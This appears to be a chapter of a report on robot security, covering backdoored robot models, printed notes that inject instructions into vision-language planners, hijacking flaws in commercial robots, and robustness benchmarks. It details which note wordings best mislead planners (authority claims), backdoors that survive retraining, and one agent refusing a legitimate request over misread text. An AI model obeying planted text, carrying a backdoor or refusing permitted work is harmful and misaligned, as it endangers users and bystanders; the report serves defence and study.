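Huang and colleagues' attack needed control of the training as well as two bad demonstrations per task. They kept the updates from normal and poisoned demonstrations apart so that the normal ones would not weaken the backdoor. In simulation, with 1 percent of the data poisoned, their method achieved the attacker's goal in 78.2 percent of trials on average, compared with 15.5 percent for the strongest earlier method, which mixed the updates. But making a robot fail its task is much easier than making it do a different one. Under GoBA, one of the earlier methods,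 robots failed their proper task in 73 to 94 percent of triggered trials, depending on the model. An attacker who can only supply data may therefore be able to make a robot fail, even without controlling what it does instead.

Some backdoors cause failures that look like ordinary errors. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained robots to fail in a chosen way, such as grasping an object a set distance off-centre. In *SilentDrift* (2026), the arm starts to drift smoothly off course only when it comes within 15 centimetres of its target. An engineer would probably suspect the camera mount first and might spend weeks recalibrating the camera.

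Retraining on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues retrained one simulated robot for 5,000 steps, the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4 to 73.4 percent, while success at normal tasks fell from 95.2 to 90.2 percent. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents a backdoor designed to survive later training by the model's users.

### Printed text that the robot follows

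An attacker can also change what a robot's sensors detect without altering its software or model. Printed text is a simple way to do this, and it can mislead a robot in two ways.

Someone can make a robot misidentify an object by putting misleading text on it, such as a "sugar" label on a jar of salt. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such labels in household robotics, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 percent on average.

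The model may also treat text in the camera image as an instruction. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) had three models plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They put one of 20 printed notes on the table, photographed the scene and checked whether the plan followed the operator's instructions or the note. GPT-4o followed the note in 27.0 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 percent. A control note reading "Have a nice day!" never produced the errors that the attack notes were meant to cause.

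The wording of the note mattered a great deal. Vague labels such as "Final collection point" never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a safety system or some other authority worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that tried to change the sorting rule never worked when the operator simply named a basket, but Gemini followed them in 38 percent of trials when the operator stated the full rule, so the more explicit instruction made the robot easier to mislead.

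Almost every time an attack succeeded, the model mentioned the note in its written reasoning. The success rate is therefore roughly

*P*(mentions the note) × *P*(follows it, if mentioned)

This is about 27 percent for GPT-4o (0.351 × 0.767) and about 5 percent for Qwen (0.242 × 0.207). Qwen mentioned the notes less often, but the larger difference was that it usually rejected the ones it mentioned. Developers can therefore make a robot safer without preventing it from reading.

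No arm moved in these trials, and the models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current robots. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) did test misleading signs on a real robotic vehicle, as well as on systems for driving, landing drones and tracking objects from the air. The method uses generative AI to find the most effective wording (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots*, 2026).

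A 2026 demonstration in Taiwan exploited the same weakness. According to iThome, a robot dog made a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman, but threw a punch when researchers placed a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the picture. VicOne, which sells security products for robots, staged the demonstration and trained the dog's model for it. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but iThome doesn't report the number of trials, and we can infer little about robots on sale from a model trained for a show.

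Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other two models. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1 percent for GPT-4o and 2.9 percent for Gemini. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack.

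Covering text would be a poor solution for a robot that has to read medicine labels, and it would also hide warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a GPT-4o agent controlling an arm ignored a note that the paint on a toy was wet, but refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The robot needs to judge which text is relevant, and attackers exploit that judgement.

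### Is a deceptive sign corruption?

A sign whose text misdirects a robot leaves every file on the robot unchanged, so it may seem odd to call the robot corrupted. If the sign comes down, the robot works normally again. Investigators who examine its software will find no tampering, and restoring a backup won't help. The fault they can fix is the model's tendency to follow text from its surroundings. That design weakness existed before the attack, and on this view the sign merely exposes it.

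But the attacker has deliberately changed something the robot depends on, and the robot then acts wrongly by itself. That fits the definition of malicious corruption used here, which includes corrupted inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues also count such attacks as intentional failures. Most attacks need a design weakness, so the presence of one here doesn't change the classification.

Filing the sign under the same heading as a changed program would be misleading without further detail, because the repairs are different. An incident record should therefore state that the inputs were corrupted and whether anyone intended it. If a shop had innocently hung the artwork that stopped the arm, the failure would have been an ordinary error rather than an attack. The boundary with real-time takeover depends on what the attacker does. Someone who leaves a sign by the road has corrupted an input, but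 someone who stands beside the robot and changes signs to direct each movement is close to controlling it live.

### Signed updates and checked start-up

A digital signature lets a robot check where a file came from. The manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The robot calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature, using the matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the robot should refuse to install it.

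Secure boot applies the same idea each time the robot is switched on. A small program that is hard to alter checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. On the ABB arm, the handheld unit loaded its software without checking a signature, so the researchers could install the false display.

Settings need signatures too, but the manufacturer can't sign every adjustment a factory makes. Quarta and colleagues suggest giving each customer a certificate to sign code for its own robots, and using the same system for settings. To avoid slowing down programmers, the robot could require signatures only in automatic mode, as long as it also restricts what unsigned programs can do in manual mode.

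These checks are hard to add to old machines. Industrial robots stay in service for many years, some lack the necessary hardware, and factories put off updates because stopping production is expensive. Signatures also show only who approved a file, not whether it is safe. A contractor with a valid key can sign a bad setting, and a manufacturer can unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor. Checked start-up won't catch a change that an attacker makes in memory after the robot has started, and neither method prevents an attack that uses a printed note.

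### Tracing data and models

Provenance is a record of where data and models came from and who changed them. For a robot, it might list who recorded each demonstration, who tuned the model and which version is installed. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the company can find every robot that used that supplier's data.

The record is much more useful if someone also examines the data. In each task of Huang and colleagues' experiment, two of the 202 training demonstrations were poisoned. A reviewer who watched 20 at random would have only about a 19 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Watching all 202 at half a minute each would take less than two hours, and an arm that moves a cup when the instruction mentions an apple is easy to spot. A full review is well worth doing for small sets but impractical for the huge collections used to train general-purpose models. A reviewer could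 also easily overlook subtler changes, such as a grasp a centimetre off-centre.

A company that buys a finished model may not get the training data. It can confirm that its copy matches the one the supplier released, but a backdoor planted during training would be in both.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

The Binghamton researchers' defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate language model to judge whether a plan is harmful, rather than trying to find the backdoor. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the robot's surroundings. It then examines the plan one action at a time, updating a record of where everything is after each step. The record matters when the steps look harmless separately, as when a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away.

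To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with giving the judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

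| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA was worse than the simple method. Checking one step at a time led them to flag harmless actions, such as walking toward a bin. PROTEA substantially raised the share of harmful plans caught by three weaker judges. Without it, when given the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7 percent, Mixtral 53.2 percent and Phi-4 50.7 percent. It therefore makes sense to use a strong judge on the whole plan and keep PROTEA for robots that have to rely on a weaker one.

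False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in the test, because nearly all real plans are harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the judge would raise about 500 false alarms for every real one, and the owner would probably switch it off.

The researchers wrote the harmful behaviours themselves rather than taking them from planners infected with MuTRAP, so the results don't directly measure how well the check stops MuTRAP. The check also needs a written plan, which many vision-language-action models don't produce, and an accurate description of the surroundings. If a false label causes the robot to identify a bottle of bleach as water, the judge will approve pouring it into a glass. The judge must also be trustworthy. If a company buys its planner and its judge from the same supplier,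 both could contain the same backdoor.

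## Real-time takeover by an attacker

In a real-time takeover, an intruder gives the orders while the robot's cameras, motors and software may all be working perfectly. The robot can still do harm because it obeys those orders, either because it can't verify who is entitled to command it or because it doesn't check.

Ordinary monitoring is poor at detecting takeovers. If an intruder drives a robot competently, the robot's motor currents and temperatures look normal, and its log may contain only valid commands.

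### Forms of takeover

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* on 27 July 2026. The advisory lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made for armed forces and security teams. Each flaw allows a different form of takeover.

The first flaw is that the robot's control interface requires no login. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi can take full control of the robot, which includes viewing its camera feeds, steering it, managing its satellite positioning and other sensors, and triggering its emergency stop.

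The second lets someone with a modified app join unnoticed while the rightful operator is using the robot, watch the video and control some functions, without disconnecting anyone. If the robot veered left, the operator would probably blame loose gravel.

The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator, give the robot orders and prevent the operator from regaining control, because the robot and the app exchange messages without any cryptographic proof of who sent them. The operator will notice the loss of control but may mistake it for a bad connection.

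INCIBE reported no fix for any of the three, and there was still none on 4 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

An attacker can also steer a robot without sending it any commands, by feeding it false position signals. A hovering drone compares its measured position with its target and flies to close the gap. If its true position is *p* and a false satellite signal adds an error *b*, the drone measures *p* + *b*. It therefore settles where *p* + *b* equals the target, which means that

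*p* = target − *b*

If the attacker makes a hovering drone's measured position drift east of its true position at one metre a second, the drone flies west at that speed while its display shows it holding still. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested this on a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The false signals made the hovering drone's measured altitude rise, so it dived to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over.

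As with misleading signs, this is a takeover only if the attacker keeps adjusting the signal to direct the drone.

### A Jeep and a surgical robot in 2015

Two demonstrations in 2015 made takeover a practical concern for engineers, though neither machine used AI to control its movements.

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a highway. Greenberg had agreed to the test. The researchers were miles away and reached the car through its internet-connected entertainment system. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission so that the accelerator stopped working. Later, at low speed in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

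When Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet in 2015, they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, because the steering accepted computer commands only under the conditions for automatic parking. A year later they got around this restriction and turned the wheel at higher speeds, but they used a laptop plugged into the car. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the first demonstration.

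The other machine was the Raven II, a robot for research on remote surgery. Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington had people use it to move small blocks between pegs while they interfered with the network between operator and robot. They delayed, dropped and altered commands, which made the arms jerky and hard to use. They also took full control of the arms, and they could trigger the robot's automatic safety stop repeatedly, making it unusable.

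The researchers attacked the Raven II, which was not a commercial surgical robot, and no patient was involved. The Raven II used a published communication format over an ordinary network, whereas surgeons at the time usually sat in the same room as the robot and used a direct cable. The demonstration is good evidence about remote surgery over the open internet but weak evidence about the operating theatres then in use.

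### Unitree, September 2025 and August 2026

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company whose walking robots are unusually cheap. The flaw affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), someone within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot's computer through the feature owners use to connect the robot to Wi-Fi.

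The robots encrypted these Bluetooth messages, but the keys were built into the software, and Makris had published them in July. The robots also ran text from the Wi-Fi settings as a command without checking it. According to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, one mistake affected four products because they share software.

Makris and Finisterre described the flaw as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without anyone's help. The attack they published only restarted the robot. They had contacted Unitree in May, and by their account it stopped replying in July. On 29 September the company said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

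Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two separate ways to take control of the computer that runs the movement of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One worked over a network, through a flaw in how a program handled file locations. The other began over Bluetooth and again involved the Wi-Fi setup feature. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could exploit a memory error in the Wi-Fi software to take control of the computer.

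Laflamme also called his attack wormable, but his test showed only that it could spread between two robots in one room. How far an infection would spread depends on how many vulnerable robots are within range. If an outbreak starts with one robot and each infected robot infects two more, the tenth round alone produces 1,024 new cases. If each infects one more only half the time, the outbreak soon dies out. The faster spread could happen in a robot maker's warehouse, but not among single robots in homes several streets apart, unless someone carried an infected one around.

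Unitree responded better this time. In July, before Laflamme published, it added the ownership check, which blocks the exact sequence he had used. He praised its security team and received $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The flaws affected software up to version 1.5.2. Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme has not checked this.

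### Shark vacuum cleaners, July 2026

The Unitree attacks that began over Bluetooth required an attacker nearby, but someone on another continent could have exploited a flaw in robot vacuums made by the American company SharkNinja.

A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate, the digital credential that identifies it to SharkNinja's cloud service on Amazon's servers. The service should have accepted the certificate only for that vacuum's own messages, but it also accepted it for commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region, which covers a large geographical area.

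CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) describes how tokay0 used this certificate to run commands on a second vacuum and control its movement. The researcher owned both vacuums. The flaw also exposed stored maps of the home, the Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live video.

To estimate how many other vacuums were at risk, tokay0 watched the traffic in one region for 24 hours. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that 1,517,605 serial numbers appeared, and that 673,816 of those devices, or 44 percent, sent a response suggesting that they supported the command feature. These are not counts of hijacked vacuums. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) points out that the researcher did not test the devices individually. Some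 may have had stricter permissions, as one older vacuum that tokay0 examined did.

SharkNinja had known about the flaw since March but did not fix it until after the researcher made it public on 13 July. The researcher recorded a fix on 20 July. Owners had nothing to install, because the flaw was in the cloud service. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem.

The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had found a similar flaw in February when he tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's security token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums. He could see live video and floor plans from homes in more than 20 countries. IAPP's *Thought for the week* reports that DJI fixed the flaw once it knew about it.

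### What criminals have done

All of these cases come from researchers or curious owners. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the Shark flaw against customers. INCIBE marks all three Vision 60 flaws as not exploited, and CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) lists the Unitree Bluetooth flaw as absent from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This evidence is limited because families can't report spying they don't notice, and many robots keep no log that would reveal an intruder.

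In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities. They used one to shout racist abuse at a family in Minnesota and another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Ecovacs blamed the Minnesota case on a password obtained elsewhere, in which case the intruder would not have needed a flaw in the robot. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have jammed and faked satellite signals to throw each other's drones off course.

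Researchers have shown that they can take over several popular models of civilian robot, and criminals have used such takeovers to harass people. There is much less public evidence of criminals using a hijacked robot to injure anyone. This may be partly because stealing data or money pays better, which would change if robots that can lift a person became common in homes.

### A database of robot flaws

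On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. VicOne, the company that staged the robot-dog demonstration in Taiwan, helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
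| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| An attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw that needs a network but no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

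The first row covers AI software as well as robots, so it doesn't mean that an attacker could reach 79 percent of robots remotely. The low share of confirmed fixes for robots is more worrying, since the share for AI software was 90 percent. But manufacturers may have repaired some of the remaining flaws without announcing it.

None of these figures is an attack rate, which would be

attacks ÷ (robots in use × years)

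The database doesn't include the number of attacks or the number of robots. Suppose one company has sold 200 inspection robots with 40 disclosed flaws, and nobody has ever attacked them. Another has sold 500,000 vacuums with one disclosed flaw, and intruders hijack 50 of them in a year, or one in every 10,000. The first company has 40 times as many disclosed flaws, but only the second company's robots have been attacked.

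The number of known flaws also depends on where people look. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A rival's robot that costs ten times as much may have fewer known flaws only because few researchers can afford to take one apart. AI also makes searching easier. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs in a test without any hints. If such tools become routine, the database will grow quickly even if robots become safer.

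The number of recorded flaws also depends on how they are counted. In CVE, the standard list of disclosed flaws, INCIBE assigned three numbers to one version of one app, while the command flaw disclosed in 2025 has one number for four Unitree models. CVE doesn't record risk, impact or repairs, according to *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum post about an earlier project. The Shark flaw had no CVE number when tokay0 published it, so a count of CVE numbers would have missed it then.

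A hospital choosing a robot can still use the database to check which flaws a manufacturer hasn't fixed, but not to estimate how likely an attack is. Engineers can use it to see which kinds of mistake recur.

### Proving who sent a command

The most direct defence is to make the robot check every command. The operator's controller and the robot share a secret key, and the controller uses it to calculate a short tag:

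tag = *F*(key, running number, command)

The robot does the same calculation and obeys the command only if the tags match and the running number is higher than the last one. If an intruder changed "left" to "right" on the way, the tags would no longer match. Without the key, the intruder would have to guess the new tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. The running number prevents the intruder from reusing a genuine command recorded earlier.

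This works only if the key stays secret, as Unitree's 2025 flaw showed. Each robot needs its own key, preferably stored in a chip that is hard to read, so that opening one robot doesn't reveal the keys to the rest.

Authentication also can't stop an attacker who controls the network from delaying or blocking commands, as Bonaci's group did, so the robot must detect when its operator's commands stop arriving and enter a safe state. To prevent anyone from sharing control unnoticed, it should accept commands from one controller at a time and show the operator every other connection. Satellite signals need a separate defence. Europe's Galileo system has begun to authenticate its navigation messages, but a robot should also check its satellite position against its cameras and motion sensors.

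### Limiting what each credential can do

The Shark vacuum proved its identity correctly. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester at Finite State, calls the flaw a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. Authentication establishes who is sending a message, and authorisation establishes what that sender may do. For example, a hotel guest's key card should not open every room just because it is genuine.

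Unitree's cloud service had the same kind of flaw because it accepted any valid account, and so did DJI's, which accepted Azdoufal's token for other people's vacuums. The remedy is to limit each credential to its own robot and to the operations it needs. Someone who extracts a vacuum's certificate can then control only the vacuum they already have, whereas without this limit the certificate may work on several hundred thousand others.

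SharkNinja could narrow permissions cheaply, without modifying any vacuums. This wouldn't remove the risk from the company's own staff, because someone has to be able to update the whole fleet. A company can require two people to approve any command that goes to more than a few robots at once, which slows down an intruder who has stolen one employee's password. It also slows down an urgent recall, but a delay of a few minutes seems acceptable.

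### Separating networks

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth. An isolated network limits who can reach the robot and keeps a hijacked robot from reaching other computers in the building.

Isolating a robot's network is a poor substitute for checking commands. Exploiting the Vision 60 flaws requires access to the robot's own Wi-Fi or local network, but anyone who gets that access faces no further barrier. Some robots can also be reached in more than one way. According to ICS-CSIRT's record of an earlier Vision 60 flaw, *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), people can connect to the robot through Wi-Fi or a mobile network, so securing only one leaves the other open. A separate home network would have protected a family's laptops from a Shark vacuum, but false orders could still have reached the vacuum through SharkNinja's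 cloud service, which it trusted.

### Stops and limits that work without the network

If the operator's only stop button is in the app, an intruder who disconnects the app also disables the button. The emergency stop therefore needs its own connection to the motors, for example through a wired button on the robot's body, so that it works even if the intruder controls the main computer.

Anyone should be able to press a robot's physical stop button without a password. A stop command sent by radio needs authentication, because otherwise a prankster could halt a whole warehouse. Designers can put the remote stop on a separate radio link with its own key. Pressing the physical button requires getting close to the robot, which is risky when a humanoid is swinging its arms, and cutting the power may make a walking robot fall.

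Limits on speed and force help before anyone reaches a button. A small processor, separate from the computer that receives remote commands, can enforce the rule

actual speed limit = the lower of (remote request, local limit)

If a robot enforces its own speed limit, and raising that limit requires a physical key at the robot, a remote user can slow the robot but can't make it exceed the limit. A 35-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has about 158 joules of kinetic energy (½*mv*²). A local limit of 1.5 metres a second reduces this to at most about 39 joules, whoever is in control.

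The separate processor is essential. An attacker could change the ABB arm's speed limits, and Miller and Valasek found a way round the Jeep's restriction on steering. Laflamme gained full control of the computer that runs the G1 EDU's movement, so a limit stored only there would not have stopped him.

Even a rightful operator can't override local limits in an emergency, and a weak, slow gripper can still turn on a gas stove or unlock a door. Speed limits are also of little use for cars, which can kill people at ordinary speeds. For a robotaxi, it makes more sense to limit which commands remote staff can give. If they can respond to the car's requests for help but can't drive it, an intruder with their access could tell the car that an intersection is clear, but the car would still brake for a pedestrian it had detected.

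## Unpredictable behaviour

The warehouse arm's engineers could not have predicted that it would take a wide path round a roll of reflective foil. Unpredictability is a gap in what people know, so testing a robot in the right situation can make it more predictable without changing the robot. How much testing helps depends on what causes the unexpected behaviour.

### Four sources of surprise

Some robots behave differently on identical inputs because their software uses random numbers. Many vision-language-action models generate a movement by refining random noise in steps, and a language model that writes plans often picks each word partly by chance. If an arm reaches round the left of a box 90 percent of the time and round the right otherwise, an engineer who watches five reaches has a 59 percent chance of seeing only the left. Developers can make the software's choices repeatable by fixing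 the starting point of its random numbers, although small differences in message timing can still change the result.

A robot with no randomness can still be hard to predict if a tiny difference in its surroundings changes what it does. Suppose a delivery robot passes obstacles on whichever side has the wider gap. If the left gap is one millimetre wider, the robot should go left, but camera noise can hide that difference and send the robot right. Small differences can also grow. If the error in a forecast of the robot's path doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten seconds. Feedback usually corrects such errors in a simple movement, but it doesn't make the fall of a nudged pile of parcels predictable.

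The foil put the robot in a situation unlike its training data. A learned controller usually acts much as it did in training when a situation resembles its training examples, but training does very little to determine how it acts when the situation is far from them. Two networks could fit the same forty thousand lifts equally well and still take different paths round the foil.

The remaining source of unpredictability is interaction, since people and other robots react to a robot while it reacts to them. Pedestrians who learn that delivery robots always stop may start walking straight at them, and tests with cautious people new to the robots would not have revealed this. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, gives traffic jams as an example of emergent behaviour, which arises from a whole group rather than any one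 member. He wrote that nobody had a general method for predicting such behaviour in groups of software agents, and that studying the agents separately would not reveal it.

Engineers can partly separate these sources by replaying a recording through the controller. If the same recording produces different movements, chance is involved. If the movement changes when they shift the image by a pixel or two, the controller is sensitive to small differences. The foil recording produced the same odd path every time, which points to the training data. Interaction is harder to study this way because the people in a recording don't react to the robot.

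### What a chess program shows

Someone playing against a strong chess program can't reliably predict its next move. If they could, they could play as well as it does. They can still predict that the move will be legal and that the program will beat them. So a person can know a great deal about the outcome while knowing very little about the next action.

Predictable behaviour can also be dangerous. Workers at the water-bottling company could have predicted that the driverless forklift would restart once its sensors detected a clear path, but that did not protect the man under the forks.

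For most purposes, being able to predict the outcome of a robot's behaviour matters more than being able to predict its next action. A hospital doesn't need to know whether a robot will pass a bed on the left or the right, as long as it never hits the patient. But bystanders need some idea of which way the robot will turn so that they can step out of its way.

Robots are less predictable than the comparison with chess suggests. A chess program can check its moves against a complete list of legal ones, and the rules are the same in every game. Nobody has written a similar list of acceptable outcomes for a kitchen, where a robot must avoid, for example, putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. For learned controllers, confidence about outcomes has therefore come mostly from tests.

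### What happens when the camera moves

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several models now succeed at nearly all of these tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the tasks with one kind of change at a time. The table gives results for two of those models and for two newer ones tested with the same changes, w²VLA (*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) and ΔWAM (*ΔWAM*, 2026).

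| Model | No change | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Layout changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 (2025 test) | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| w²VLA (June 2026) | 88.6% | 9.8% | 87.0% | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 86.8% | 58.4% | 91.2% |

Progress since 2025 has been large but uneven. When the arm started in an unfamiliar position, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.2 percent of trials, π0 in 6.6 percent and ΔWAM in 96.2 percent. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model from May 2026 that succeeded in 98.3 percent of trials under changed lighting and 82.1 percent with a changed layout. A moved camera remains difficult, and even the best of the models compared with ΔWAM succeeded in only about 76 percent of those trials.

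Moving the camera causes so many failures because it changes where everything appears in the image, and the model has learned to connect positions in the image with arm movements. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 percent of trials after the main camera moved.

A robot can score well on reworded instructions without paying much attention to them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to fetch the soup anyway. Rewording had little effect on the models partly because they hardly used the words. Predicting such a robot's next action from its instructions would fail whenever the instructions differed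 from what it usually does.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, published in October 2026, describes high-scoring models that carried out the usual grasp even after researchers had removed the object. The 17 models succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5 percent of unchanged trials. Their success rates fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 percent when researchers made changes before the task started, and to between 35.3 and 81.8 percent when they made changes during it. The effect of timing would be hard to guess. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7 percent of trials when the container had moved before the start and in 29.2 percent when it moved partway through, but with camera changes it succeeded in only 6.3 percent of trials when the change came before the start and in 60.8 percent when it came during the task.

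In November, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The models' average success rates fell from a range of 79 to 97 percent to a range of 39.7 to 62.7 percent. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent of its normal success rate with mild motion blur but only 2.2 percent with strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 percent at every strength. Even at the mildest setting, adding distracting text to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and one other model with less than 2 percent of their normal success rates, while the other five kept at least 60 percent. An engineer could not have predicted these results from the models' normal scores, which were similar for most of the seven.

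### The same tests on real arms

Simulated images differ from real ones, so results on real robots are stronger evidence. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes 200 trials on a Franka arm, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. The researchers moved the target object a short distance and put a different object in its usual place. Successes by a model called π0.5 then fell from ten out of ten to one in a pick-and-place task, and from ten to none in a simpler task of moving an object across the table. A second model, LaWAM, went from eight successes to none in both tasks.

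In simulation, these models coped well with an extra object of the same colour or shape as the target. They had trouble when another object was in the target's familiar position, because they often reached there anyway. Ten trials are too few to give a precise success rate, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from ten successes to none.

Delaying the images from one camera by a single planning cycle reduced π0.5 to two successes in ten at pick-and-place but did not change its score in the simpler task. A team that tested only the simpler task would have concluded that the delay was harmless.

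Some newer models do better on real hardware. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9 percent over six tasks on AgiBot's G1 robot with unfamiliar object placement, lighting and backgrounds. That was 15.7 percentage points higher than π0.5's. However, these changes were milder than putting the wrong object in the target's place, and the model's developers ran the comparison themselves.

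Testing every combination is as impractical here as it is for a robot's settings. Ten camera positions, ten wordings, ten layouts and ten table heights make 10,000 combinations, which would take about 333 hours to test at two minutes a trial. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method that uses earlier results to choose the most informative combinations to test next. It typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of 100, which is useful but still leaves most of the 10,000 combinations untested.

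These tests are evidence of unpredictability because the effect of a change depends so much on the model, the task and the moment. A low success rate alone would not be enough, since a robot that fails every time its camera moves is predictable once somebody knows about the fault, and its owner can bolt the camera down. The tests also count only whether the robot finished its task, so an arm that stops with an empty gripper and one that knocks a glass onto the floor both score zero.

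### Waymo and the closed lanes

Driverless cars have had the same problem on public roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes 13 cases in which the company's cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. In six of these cases, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

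Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. In June it recalled the software on 3,871 cars. The update made the cars better at recognising these zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistance more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

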